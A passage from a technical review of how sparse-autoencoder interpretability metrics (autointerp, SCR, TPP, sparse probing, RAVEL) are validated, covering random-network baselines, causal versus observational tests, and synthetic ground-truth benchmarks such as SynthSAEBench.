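- **Random, including embeddings:** random numbers in every weight matrix, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights. This includes the embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input.
- **Random, excluding embeddings:** the same, but with the trained embeddings left in place.
- **Control:** the trained model, but with fresh random noise in place of a token's embedding each time the token appears. The same word never looks the same twice, so latents have nothing consistent to respond to.

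They scored 100 latents per SAE, mainly with fuzzing, a variant of autointerp in which some words in each test text are marked and the judge decides whether they fit the description. The score is the probability that the judge rates a correctly marked text above an incorrectly marked one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

On Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across layers, while the control stayed near 0.5. The scores also did not distinguish trained from random versions of Pythia-410M. Using the detection task from SAEBench instead of fuzzing gave similar results.

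Heap and colleagues plot the averages as curves, but also list scores for two randomly chosen latents from every fourth layer of Pythia-6.9B. From layer 0 to layer 16, the ten latents from the trained model average 0.92, compared with 0.83 for the ten from the random version with trained embeddings and 0.51 for the ten from the control. The gap between 0.92 and 0.83 is a little under two standard errors, so these samples are too small to show whether trained models score slightly higher.

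The paper's title is stronger than its results, which Heap and colleagues say hold "in many settings". Random versions of the smallest model, Pythia-70M, scored relatively low, and the gap between trained and random versions narrowed as models grew. Earlier work on one-layer language models also found that autointerp separated trained from random networks well. SAEs also recovered much more meaningful structure from networks trained on chess games than from random ones.

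### Random parts inside the autoencoder

Korznikov and colleagues randomized parts of the SAE rather than the language model. Their "soft-frozen decoder", the baseline from the previous section, keeps each direction's cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or more. Of two stricter baselines, one fixes the decoder at random values and the other fixes the encoder, and both train the rest of the SAE. The table gives results for one SAE design on Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three seeds. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces.

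| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, 1 latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs, but no single baseline does so on every metric. The frozen decoder comes closest on sparse probing but does badly on RAVEL, and the soft-frozen decoder does the reverse. The paper's 30 comparisons cover three layers, two SAE designs and five baselines. Even with only three seeds, the trained SAE was significantly better on explained variance in all 30, on sparse probing in 21 and on RAVEL in 20.

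The fully trained SAE scored 0.90 on autointerp and the soft-frozen one scored 0.88, in a single run with 200 latents from each. This small difference is weak evidence about random latents, because autointerp uses only the encoder, which was trained without constraint in the soft-frozen SAE. The SAE with a frozen encoder is a better test, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7.

Training can also make the soft-frozen decoder's directions less random. Suppose a latent's starting direction r is at right angles to a concept's direction c. Training can move the latent to 0.8r + 0.6c, which has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with r and 0.6 with c. Unrelated directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the directions have almost no chance of starting with a similarity of at least 0.8 to a given concept,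 but training can still move them most of the way to that level.

### Is the score broken, or does it measure describability?

The scores on random networks may be high because the metric is broken, so that latents do well regardless of their descriptions. Or the metric may correctly measure describability, meaning how well a short description lets a reader predict when a latent fires.

Random networks can have describable latents because text is structured. A random network still gives the word "papers" the same embedding each time, and its later layers preserve some of that signal. An SAE can therefore learn a latent that fires on "papers", and Heap and colleagues found one in the Step 0 version of Pythia-6.9B. Describing this latent as "fires on the word 'papers'" is accurate and should score highly, even though the network has learned nothing about papers.

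The control scored no better than guessing, though it should have scored well too if the score were completely broken. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) tested the role of the description more directly with simulation, a variant in which the judge predicts how strongly a latent fires on each token. The predictions correlated with the true activity at 0.331 when the judge had the right descriptions and at 0.013 when Chen shuffled the descriptions among 49 latents.

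However, fuzzing has faults. Chen examined 1,001 fuzzing runs for GPT-2 Small on Neuronpedia, a website that hosts descriptions of latents. Most firing examples there are cropped so that the strongest token is in the centre. Based on Chen's reconstruction of the marks, a rule that ignores the description and answers "yes" whenever the centre token is marked would get a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the descriptions.

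The judges probably didn't use this shortcut much, because they rarely followed it in the few cases where it gave the wrong answer. SAEBench's test texts have no marks, so this shortcut isn't available there.

A few of the scores in Heap and colleagues' printed examples also seem inaccurate. One latent from a random network fires on words such as "haunted" and "undaunted" but is described as firing on "ol", often at the end of a word. It scored 0.926. The judge may have relied on the part about word endings. Van der Ben and colleagues found that rewording the descriptions changed fuzzing scores for single latents a great deal, which is another reason to distrust those scores. On Pythia-160M, the reliability of a latent's score across paraphrases was 0.24 for fuzzing and 0.82 for detection.

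If random networks only pass on the structure of text, each of their latents should respond mostly to a single word. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens, using entropy, which is zero if all the activity is on one token. Entropy rose with depth in the trained model but stayed low in the random ones, as predicted.

In layer 16 of Pythia-6.9B, a latent from a random network fires on the word "record" and has an entropy of 0.001. A latent from the same layer of the trained model fires on numbers in contexts such as street addresses and has an entropy of 0.414. Their autointerp scores are almost the same, at 0.969 and 0.957. Both latents are easy to describe, but only the one from the trained model requires the network to use context.

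Describability therefore explains the overall results better, although fuzzing is an unreliable measure of it for individual latents. Describability also explains the chess result, since a useful chess concept such as a fork doesn't correspond to a single move the way many language concepts correspond to a word. A high score on a trained model is good evidence that people can describe its latents. To show that the latents reflect something the model learned, researchers also need scores from a random version of the same model and a measure such as entropy. Entropy alone isn't enough, because it was high in the control, where latents follow no pattern.

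### A perfect detector that changes nothing

A latent can reflect something the model learned and still have little effect on what the model does. Imagine a model whose activations contain two numbers, a and b. For names the model recognises, both are 0. For names it doesn't recognise, a is 4 and b is 2. The model declines to answer if

0.01a + b > 1

An SAE has one latent for each number. Both latents fire on all texts with unfamiliar names and no others, so "unfamiliar names" describes them equally well and they deserve the same autointerp score. But zeroing the first latent on an unfamiliar name only lowers the total from 2.04 to 2.00, and the model still declines to answer. Zeroing the second instead lowers the total to 0.04, and the model answers.

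For a small intervention, the effect on the output is roughly

change in output ≈ change in the latent's activity × (d · g)

where d is the latent's decoder direction and g is the gradient, which gives the output's sensitivity to each number in the activation. Here g is (0.01, 1). Autointerp uses neither d nor g, so it can't distinguish the two latents.

Fitting a line to the model's behaviour on ordinary text doesn't help either. Across these names, a and b always rise together, and the total rises by 2.04 when a rises by 4. A probe that uses only a would therefore give an estimate of 0.51 per unit of a, about 50 times the true effect of 0.01, because that figure includes the effect of b.

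### Observational scores against ablation and steering

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, found errors of this size in real models. They studied four pairs of models and SAEs, from the GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families, on 11 tasks. The effects predicted by probes were typically tens to hundreds of times larger than those predicted by the model's own gradient.

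They then ablated single latents to test how well each method predicted whether the correct answer would become more or less likely. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient got the direction right 91–97% of the time and the probe only 17–35%. The probe did worse than the 50% expected from guessing, perhaps partly because it reads only the last token and predicts no change for latents that fire only on earlier ones.

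In one example, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the latent that an observational method ranked first barely changed this probability, while ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their results, so it doesn't show how common such mismatches are.

That study included no autointerp scores, but its argument applies to them too. Running a model on existing text shows how its output varies when activations change in the combinations that occur naturally. An intervention can change one activation without the others that usually change with it, and observations of natural text don't determine how the output will respond. Gradients provide this information, at least for small changes.

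Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, describe a latent in Gemma-2-2B-it that is much like the weak lever in the toy model. They asked the model about 50 invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 real ones. The latent fired for 88% of the invented things and none of the real ones, but amplifying it by up to 50 times did not make the model decline to answer more often. A direction based on the difference between the two groups' average activations separated them perfectly, but adding it made the model decline less often.

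Sometimes the same direction can both detect and control a behaviour. When the same model wrote data in JSON format, researchers could use one direction both to identify whether it would wrap the output in code markers and to stop it from doing so. Galeone and colleagues also tested whether the angle between the best detecting direction and the best controlling direction predicts which behaviours people can steer. It did not, so they had to intervene to find out.

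Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, found that three attribution methods agreed with one another but predicted the effects of interventions poorly. They trained probes to classify film reviews as positive or negative from GPT-2 Small's latents, then used each method to estimate how much each latent contributed to a probe's answer. For a small neural network probe with 116 latents, the methods' rankings had correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another, but at most 0.28 with the size of each latent's steering effect. None of the methods predicted the direction of the effect.

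This is the pattern Campbell and Fiske warned about, since the three methods share a probe. The probe may also explain why gradients did poorly here but well for Guo and colleagues. Xie and Al-Moubayed took the gradient of the probe's answer and then measured changes in the language model's output, while Guo and colleagues took the gradient of that output itself. A gradient through the probe shows what the probe depends on, which may differ from what the language model depends on.

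The steering measurements were also noisy. Xie and Al-Moubayed measured whether the model favoured "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. When they edited reviews to make the sentiment more positive or more negative, this measure moved in the expected direction only 70–77% of the time. Such noise lowers every correlation with the measure.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence on autointerp itself in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, computed SAEBench's autointerp score for each SAE, and measured how well 100 of each SAE's latents could steer the model. The steering score depends on whether the model's text expresses the intended concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently.

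The two scores had a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.298, so in a random pair of SAEs, the one with the higher autointerp score also steers better about 65% of the time, ignoring ties. The correlation was strongest in SAEs with about 50 latents active at a time (τ = 0.54). It was weak or absent in SAEs with several hundred active, and slightly negative at around 520 (τ = −0.22), though the negative value could be due to chance.

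Wang and colleagues then selected latents whose amplification most changed the model's confidence about the next token. This improved steering by about half compared with the best existing selection method, and the correlation between steering performance and autointerp scores fell to about zero. Autointerp is therefore at best a weak guide for choosing an SAE to steer with. The analysis compares whole SAEs, so it doesn't show whether easily described latents steer better than hard-to-describe ones in the same SAE.

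### Limits of interventions

Interventions can mislead as well. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a review of 138 studies, discusses a case in which an intervention changed a model's answer through a pathway that is normally inactive, so the result did not show how the model usually reaches its answer. Ablation can also miss a pathway that the model normally uses, because removing it may change nothing if another pathway carries the same information.

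A weak effect therefore doesn't prove that a latent is unused, nor does a strong effect prove that the model normally uses it. Steering and ablation are the right tests for someone who wants to change a model's behaviour, but only one kind of evidence among several for someone who wants to explain it. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents find relevant latents, scores activation and steering separately.

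### The case for autointerp in exploration

Many uses of SAEs don't require latents that change the model's output when intervened on. A researcher may want to search thousands of latents for unexpected topics in a dataset, or flag texts that mention a dangerous subject. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* uses latents to find patterns in text, so the descriptions only need to be accurate for that text. Even a latent from an SAE trained on a randomly initialized network could be useful for this.

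Lamsiyah and colleagues also argue that, in language models, a supervised probe can outperform an SAE when the researcher already knows which concept to look for, but a dictionary of described latents may suggest concepts that nobody thought to test. Each description is then a hypothesis, and a wrong one wastes some follow-up work. Heap and colleagues likewise call autointerp useful but insufficient, and they don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models.

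This defence is convincing for exploration, but it makes the quality of the descriptions more important. If a latent described as "hospital staff" fires only on nurses, a researcher who uses it to search for hospital staff will miss the texts about doctors. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore regard success on unseen texts as only moderate evidence for a description, and ask for closely related counterexamples for strong evidence.

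## Artificial data with known true features

Researchers know where a shuffled or random SAE belongs in the ranking only because the damage is so severe. To test whether a metric can correctly rank two working SAEs, they would need a list of the concepts the language model uses, which nobody has.

Artificial data can be built from known features. An experimenter chooses a list of directions, generates each activation by adding a few of them together, and trains SAEs on the activations alone. The experimenter can then rank the SAEs by how well they match the list and check the metrics against that ranking.

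### How SynthSAEBench generates activations

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built an artificial model with 16,384 features, each of which is a fixed direction in 768 dimensions. An activation is

x = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + b

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i, cᵢ is how strongly it fires, and b is a constant offset. Most of the strengths are zero, and about 34 features fire at a time.

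Because there are far more features than dimensions, the feature directions have to overlap. A feature's cosine similarity with its nearest neighbour averages about 0.15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would produce the same average in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. Firing rates range from 40% for the most common feature to 0.05% for the rarest.

The model also has a hierarchy, with 10,880 of the features forming 128 trees. Each tree has three levels below the root, and every feature above the lowest level has four children. A child can fire only if its parent does, and at most one of the four siblings fires at a time. For example, an "animal" feature could have "dog" and "bird" children that never fire together.

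The SAEs have only 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, because a real language model probably also has more features than any SAE has latents. Ideally, an SAE would learn the 4,096 most common features, which account for about 25 of the 34 that fire at a time, and leave out the rest.

### GT-MCC and GT-F1

GT-MCC (ground-truth mean correlation coefficient) compares directions. It pairs each latent with a different true feature, choosing the pairs that give the highest total similarity, and averages the absolute cosine similarity over the pairs.

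GT-F1 compares firing. It treats each latent as a detector for the true feature it matches best. Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's firings that the latent catches. The two combine as

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and GT-F1 is the average over latents.

Suppose there are two true features, nurse with direction (1, 0) and woman with direction (0, 1), each present in 20 of 100 texts. SAE A's latents have exactly the right directions, but each fires on the 20 texts with its feature and on 20 others. SAE B's latents fire on exactly the right texts, but their directions are (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8).

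| | GT-MCC | Precision | Recall | GT-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE A | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| SAE B | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

SAE A is better on GT-MCC and SAE B is better on GT-F1. A's directions would be more useful for steering a model towards "nurse", while B's latents would be more useful for flagging texts about nurses.

The same reversal occurs in trained SAEs. The documentation for Decode Research's *SynthSAEBench* lists these results for SAEs with 25 latents active:

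| Design | GT-MCC | GT-F1 | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.793 | 0.879 | 0.779 |
| BatchTopK | 0.757 | 0.732 | 0.792 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.693 | 0.446 | 0.835 |
| Standard ReLU | 0.604 | 0.556 | 0.765 |

Matching Pursuit picks latents one at a time, each time choosing the one that best fits what the earlier ones left unexplained. It scores higher than the standard design on GT-MCC but lower on GT-F1. It has the best reconstruction of the four designs and the worst GT-F1, so reconstruction is a poor guide even here. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso squeezed the features into fewer dimensions, its reconstruction improved while its GT-MCC and GT-F1 fell. They conclude that it exploits accidental overlaps between directions.

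### Three metrics tested on 35 autoencoders

Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this data, using five designs at seven sparsity levels, and built artificial versions of three metrics. In sparse probing, the probe predicts whether a feature, or a combination such as "feature 17 and feature 1,098", is firing. For TPP, four sibling features replace the professions. For SCR, one feature replaces profession and a feature from another tree replaces gender. The table shows each metric's rank correlation with the two truth measures across the 35 SAEs.

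| Metric | Latents used or ablated | GT-MCC | GT-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 1 | +0.70 | +0.31 |
| | 16 | +0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, combinations | 1 | +0.48 | +0.47 |
| | 16 | +0.87 | +0.51 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| | 100 | +0.46 | −0.57 |
| | 500 | +0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR | 10 | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| | 100 | −0.15 | −0.34 |
| | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

With 35 independent SAEs, chance would produce a correlation beyond ±0.33 only about 5% of the time. Some settings, including TPP with 500 latents ablated, appear to use only 15 of the SAEs, which raises that threshold to about ±0.5.

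Sparse probing tracks GT-MCC fairly well, which is surprising because sparse probing uses only the encoder and GT-MCC only the decoder. Chanin points out that a probe can set its own threshold and so ignore a latent's weak firings on the wrong inputs, whereas GT-F1 counts every firing. GT-MCC is similarly unaffected by latents that fire too often.

Sparse probing also has a ceiling. With 16 latents, its accuracy on single features is above 0.99 for almost every trained SAE, even though their GT-MCC ranges from 0.56 to 0.79. Sparse probing can't distinguish a good SAE from a better one on this task. The ceiling probably matters less on real models, where sparse-probing scores in Chanin's repeated runs, with up to five latents, were between 0.70 and 0.87.

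Baker and Li ablated between 2 and 20 latents in their comparison. In that range, the results on artificial data favour SCR over TPP, and therefore the variational SAE over the baseline, whereas the evidence from real checkpoints favoured TPP. The two ways of validating the metrics therefore disagree about the same comparison as the metrics themselves. With 500 latents ablated, SCR does badly on both kinds of validation.

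TPP may also have had a harder test than SCR. Chanin built its tasks from siblings at the lowest level of the trees. Features get rarer at each level down, so these siblings are the rarest third of the 4,096 features an SAE is supposed to learn (numbers 2,688 to 4,095). SCR needs two features that fire together at least 100 times in 60,000 activations, which favours common ones. If SAEs learn rare features badly, a TPP score based on them may be a poor measure of the SAE as a whole. Repeating the test with siblings from a higher level would show how much this matters.

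TPP's negative correlations with GT-F1 could also have a simple cause. In four of the five designs, GT-F1 falls as more latents become active, and Karvonen and colleagues found that TPP tends to favour SAEs with many active latents on real models. A metric that simply rose with the number of active latents would correlate negatively with GT-F1. Computing the correlations separately at each sparsity level would test this.

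### Features the autoencoder is too small to hold

Chanin used the 12,288 features beyond the first 4,096 as a negative control. If an SAE doesn't represent a feature, its score on that feature should be unrelated to its overall quality.

Sparse probing passed this control. Its correlation with GT-MCC was +0.01 to +0.23 on single left-out features and −0.22 to −0.41 on combinations. For TPP, the correlation on left-out features was +0.42 with ten latents ablated and +0.71 with 500. Both values were higher than those for the features the SAE was supposed to represent. Chanin suspects that TPP partly measures how latents mix the features they represent with those they leave out. SCR has no such control because the left-out features rarely fire together.

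This control is not clear-cut, because a left-out feature in a tree fires only when its parent does, and its parent is always among the first 4,096 features. A better SAE may therefore give a probe more information about the left-out feature even if the metric works correctly.

Sparse probing also failed the control on two variants of the artificial model, where its correlations on single left-out features were +0.67 and +0.73. Chanin attributes this to features firing more often, which gives other latents more chance to reveal them. This explanation fits only one variant, because the other changed how much firing strengths vary and kept firing rates the same. If sparse probing can fail this control and still be a good metric, the same failure is weak evidence against TPP.

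### A perfect autoencoder below eleven trained ones

Chanin also built a perfect SAE by hand, using the true directions of the first 4,096 features and an encoder that returns their exact strengths. Its GT-MCC and GT-F1 are both 1, but 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than it did on SCR with ten latents ablated.

This error may not carry over to trained SAEs, because training for reconstruction would not produce the hand-built SAE. In Chanin's 2026 post *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, a decoder trained with perfect firing reached a GT-MCC of only about 0.87. An SAE with too few latents can reconstruct better by shifting its directions towards features it has no latents for. But the correlation of −0.64 when 500 latents are ablated comes entirely from trained SAEs, so SCR's tendency to penalise better SAEs also needs an explanation.

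No published experiment appears to have tested why this happens, so the two explanations here are conjectures. One is that SCR doesn't adjust the biased probe's threshold after the ablation. In the earlier example of professors and nurses, removing all of the gender signal shifted the probe's outputs so far that the probe scored worse than when only part of the signal was removed. Ablating a matching "man" latent as well would have cancelled the shift, but in the artificial data no latent represents the absence of a feature. The perfect SAE therefore removes the whole cue and causes the full shift, while a mediocre SAE may remove about the right amount. As more latents are ablated, the better SAEs would then be the first to remove too much.

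The other explanation is damage to the target feature. A list of 500 latents covers an eighth of the dictionary, so it probably includes some that carry the feature the probe should detect. Suppose a good SAE keeps this feature in one latent and a poor SAE spreads it evenly over ten. If the list includes the good SAE's one latent, the probe can do no better than chance. If it includes three of the poor SAE's ten, 70% of the signal remains and the probe may still work. A wrong choice of latents therefore does more damage when an SAE concentrates a concept in one latent, as it is supposed to.

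Refitting the threshold after each ablation would separate these two explanations. If the perfect SAE then ranked first and the correlation at 500 became positive, the threshold would be the cause. If the correlation stayed negative, damage to the target feature would be more likely. Longer training may also concentrate concepts, and either problem could then explain why SCR falls on real checkpoints when many latents are ablated.

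### Passing on either truth measure

Chanin counts a metric as successful if it tracks either GT-MCC or GT-F1. TPP with 500 latents ablated would pass because its correlation with GT-MCC is +0.60, even though SAEs whose latents fire at the right times tend to get lower TPP scores. The case against TPP at that setting therefore depends on the negative control and on TPP's decline during training.

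Neither GT-MCC nor GT-F1 is sufficient alone, so a stricter rule would need a better measure of truth. Shuffling a decoder's directions among its latents doesn't change GT-MCC, because the set of directions stays the same and they can be paired up again. The same shuffling ruined the Gemma Scope SAE's scores on RAVEL and SCR. It should lower GT-F1 as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso define it, because their version uses each latent's direction to decide which feature the latent should detect. But SAE B in the example above would still get a perfect GT-F1, even though its directions are wrong.

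The two measures can move in opposite directions when only the data changes. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made firing strengths more variable, GT-MCC rose and GT-F1 fell for every design. They suggest that strong firings make a feature's direction easier to learn, and that weak ones are hard to distinguish from noise. So "SAE quality" is not a single property even when the true features are known, and a researcher has to decide whether directions or firing matter more for the intended use.

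### Small tests on other artificial models

Chanin repeated the test on three variants of the artificial model, training five new SAEs on each and using one random seed for the tasks. The table gives correlations with GT-MCC among the trained SAEs.

| Artificial model | SCR, 10 ablated | Sparse probing, 16 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (35 SAEs) | +0.65 | +0.49 |
| More variable firing strengths (5 SAEs) | +0.90 | +0.90 |
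| Features fire half as often (5 SAEs) | +0.30 | 0.00 |
| Features fire 1.5 times as often (5 SAEs) | −0.10 | +1.00 |

Chanin argues that SCR's correlations, which range from +0.90 to −0.10 across three variants, differ too much for the choice of tasks to be the only source of noise. But the choice of SAEs also adds noise, and five SAEs is a very small sample. If the true correlation were +0.65 on every variant, then by a standard approximation, 95% of results from five SAEs would fall between about −0.5 and +0.97. All three observed correlations are within that range.

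Sparse probing's correlations range just as widely, from 0.00 to +1.00. Chanin attributes the zero to the unusual way GT-MCC changes with sparsity on that variant and does not count it as a failure. That may be right, but SCR's −0.10 could have a similar explanation. The sign change in SCR's correlation between 10 and 500 ablated latents is much stronger evidence against SCR, because it occurs within the main panel of 35 SAEs. But each seed supplied only 9 to 12 SCR tasks there, and the correlation also depends on the batch size used to train the probes.

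Autointerp and RAVEL can't be tested on this data. Autointerp needs text for a judge to read, and RAVEL needs a language model whose answers can change. So two of the metrics that Chanin recommends have no check against known features.

### How closely the artificial model resembles a real one

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present the benchmark as a minimum standard. Its activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, which SAEs are built to find, so an SAE design that fails on it is unlikely to succeed on a language model. The argument is weaker for metrics, since a metric could fail because of a peculiarity of the artificial tasks, such as having no latent for a feature's absence.

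The evidence for the model's realism is that it reproduces two patterns from real SAEs. First, the best SAE reaches a GT-F1 of about 0.88, while probes trained on the labels average 0.97, and SAEs also trail such probes on language models. Second, Matryoshka SAEs do best despite their poor reconstruction, as in SAEBench. Using this second match to support an audit of SAEBench is partly circular, because SCR and TPP are among the metrics that put Matryoshka SAEs ahead there.

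The Matryoshka result also depends on the hierarchy in the data. Korznikov and colleagues generated data from 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions, with no hierarchy, and gave each SAE 3,200 latents. When firing rates varied widely, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, but Matryoshka, BatchTopK and JumpReLU recovered only 7–9%, mostly the most common ones. A design that does best on one kind of artificial data can do badly on another, and the same could be true of metrics.

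Nobody knows which settings are realistic, because the number of features in a language model, their correlations and the depth of their hierarchy are all unknown. The assumption that each feature has a single direction may also be wrong for some concepts. For example, a model could represent the days of the week as points around a circle, in which case there would be no single true direction for Tuesday that GT-MCC could compare with a latent.

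One way to test artificial data is to check whether improvements on it carry over to language models. In Chanin's post, Anthropic's model Claude redesigned the Matryoshka SAE largely on its own, raising GT-F1 from 0.88 to 0.97 and GT-MCC from 0.78 to 0.84. Chanin had not been able to show that the changes helped on language models, and one change seemed to break there. The new design may be overfitted to a single artificial model. But the SAEBench scores were noisy and often contradictory, with TPP rising while SCR fell, so a real improvement could have gone undetected.

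## Changing the datasets and the probes

SCR, TPP and sparse probing all need labelled texts and probes trained on them. The choice of texts or probes could make two metrics disagree about the same SAEs. Researchers can test this by changing the texts or the probes and scoring the SAEs again.

### Class imbalance

A dataset is imbalanced when one class is much larger than another. Suppose probe A recognises 40% of nurses and wrongly flags 2% of other people, while probe B recognises 90% of nurses and wrongly flags 6% of other people. The table compares them on two invented sets of 1,000 biographies.

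| Test set | Probe | Nurses found | Nurses missed | Others flagged | Others rejected | Accuracy | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 nurses, 950 others | A | 20 | 30 | 19 | 931 | 0.951 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| | B | 45 | 5 | 57 | 893 | 0.938 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| 500 nurses, 500 others | A | 200 | 300 | 10 | 490 | 0.690 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| | B | 450 | 50 | 30 | 470 | 0.920 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

AUC is the probability that a probe gives a random nurse a higher score than a random other person, with ties counted as half. These probes output only "yes" or "no", so their AUC is the average of the share of nurses labeled "yes" and the share of others labeled "no".

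With 5% nurses, probe A has the higher accuracy, but it misses most of the nurses. A probe that always output "no" would be almost as accurate, at 0.950. With 50% nurses, probe B has much higher accuracy than A, even though neither probe has changed. B has the higher F1 and AUC on both sets. AUC stays the same across the two sets, but B's F1 rises from 0.59 to 0.92, so F1 scores from datasets with different proportions of nurses aren't comparable.

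AUC also doesn't depend on where a probe's threshold is, which could help with SCR. In the earlier example of four biographies, removing the whole gender signal left accuracy at 0.50 because the threshold was in the wrong place. The same probe's AUC rises from 0.75 before the ablation to 1 after it. Computing SCR with both accuracy and AUC would therefore show how much of its odd behaviour comes from the threshold.

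Class imbalance is probably mild in SAEBench, the standard benchmark. Karvonen and colleagues chose the classes in its sparse-probing tasks to keep at least 20% of texts positive. On a test set at that limit, always answering "no" would score 0.80. Scores with one latent are often lower, so many of the test sets must be closer to balanced. SCR's test set is balanced by design.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of imbalance. They varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95% in 19 steps and measured AUC. Adding SAE probes to a set of ordinary probing methods did not meaningfully improve the results at any step. However, the experiment compared SAEs with other methods, not with one another.

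### Correlation between concepts

Two concepts can be strongly correlated in a dataset whose classes are perfectly balanced. Take 500 nurses and 500 professors, of whom 500 are women and 500 are men. If 450 of the nurses are women and 450 of the professors are men, the correlation between profession and gender is

(450 × 450 − 50 × 50) / 500² = 0.8

Fixing this requires changing the mix of profession and gender combinations, which adding more nurses or more women wouldn't necessarily do. SCR deliberately sets the correlation to 1 in the biased training set and to 0 in the test set.

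In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) varied the correlation between concepts while keeping the language model fixed. They used a grammar to generate about 383,000 sentences with four labelled concepts: voice, tense, sentiment and domain (such as science or news). They then trained SAEs on versions of this data in which the correlation between a pair of values, such as positive sentiment and the science domain, ranged from 0 to 1.

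One of their measures, which they call MCC, correlates each concept's label with the activity of the latent that best matches the concept. It differs from GT-MCC, which compares directions. For ordinary supervised probes and one SAE design, MCC stayed fairly steady as the correlation between concepts rose to 0.5, then fell at higher correlations. Strong correlation between concepts can therefore lower a score even for methods trained on the labels.

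Two further measures separate ideas that SCR and TPP combine. Disentanglement is high if each latent helps to predict only one concept:

D = 1 − H

where H is the entropy of the latent's importance across the concepts, scaled so that its maximum is 1. With four concepts, a latent that matters for only one has a D of 1, a latent split equally between two has 0.5, and a latent that matters equally for all four has 0. Completeness uses the same formula in the other direction and is high if each concept depends on only one latent.

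The SAEs scored high on disentanglement but low on completeness. Most latents encoded a single concept, but each concept was spread over many latents. Probes generally kept improving noticeably until they used at least ten latents. Such an SAE could do badly on SCR or TPP when only a few latents are ablated, even if none of its latents mixed concepts.

### High disentanglement, unselective steering

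Mueller and colleagues then tested whether they could change one concept without changing the others. For each concept, they used gradients to choose a single latent, set it to five times its highest value in the training data, and used probes on the model's last layer to measure every concept. Selectivity is the size of the change in the intended concept divided by the total size of the changes in the others.

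Average selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.33 in 11 of the 12 listed combinations of model, SAE design and correlation. At 0.3, the unintended changes add up to more than three times the intended one. That total covers seven to nine values of other concepts, such as "past tense" and "news", so each changes only roughly 40% as much as the target. This is still far from the clean separation that the disentanglement scores suggest.

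Correlation between the concepts in the training data doesn't explain why the disentanglement score and the steering test disagree. They disagreed even when the concepts were almost uncorrelated. The ReLU SAEs had an average selectivity of 0.30 on Pythia-70M and 0.25 on Gemma-2-2B, whether the correlation was 0.1 or 0.9.

Differences between the kinds of test better explain the disagreement. The disentanglement score measures which latents predict a concept in the middle of the model, while the steering test measures how changing a latent affects every concept by the end of the model. The steering test also relies on one latent per concept, although most concepts were spread over several. Setting a latent to five times its usual maximum may cause side effects that a smaller change would not.

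In a third test, Mueller and colleagues steered with two latents at once and found that the combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects. Latents can still interfere when their effects add this way. Suppose one latent raises positive sentiment by 2 and past tense by 1, and another raises past tense by 3. Steering with both raises past tense by 4, the sum of their separate effects, but the first latent still changes tense when someone only wants to change sentiment.

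Other interventions can be more selective. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller chose which latents to ablate in Gemma-2-9B either by their attribution to a biased output or by their correlation with a demographic group. Ablating latents chosen by attribution reduced race and gender stereotypes about professions while preserving the model's ability to recognise demographics from names. The concepts, the intervention and the way of choosing latents all differ from those in Mueller and colleagues' test, so any of them could explain the better result.

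### Deleting gendered words

Some datasets are so easy that a high score may not require disentangled concepts. In Bias in Bios, words such as "she", "his" and "Mrs" reveal a person's gender. A profession classifier trained on the biased biographies with such words deleted reaches 93.7% accuracy without any SAE, compared with 93.1% for SHIFT after retraining.

This comparison favours word deletion somewhat, because the 93.7% comes from a classifier on layer 1 of Pythia-70M. On layer 4, which SHIFT used, word deletion reached 86.5%, slightly below SHIFT's 88.5% before retraining. A researcher who only wanted an unbiased classifier could still choose layer 1 and skip the SAE.

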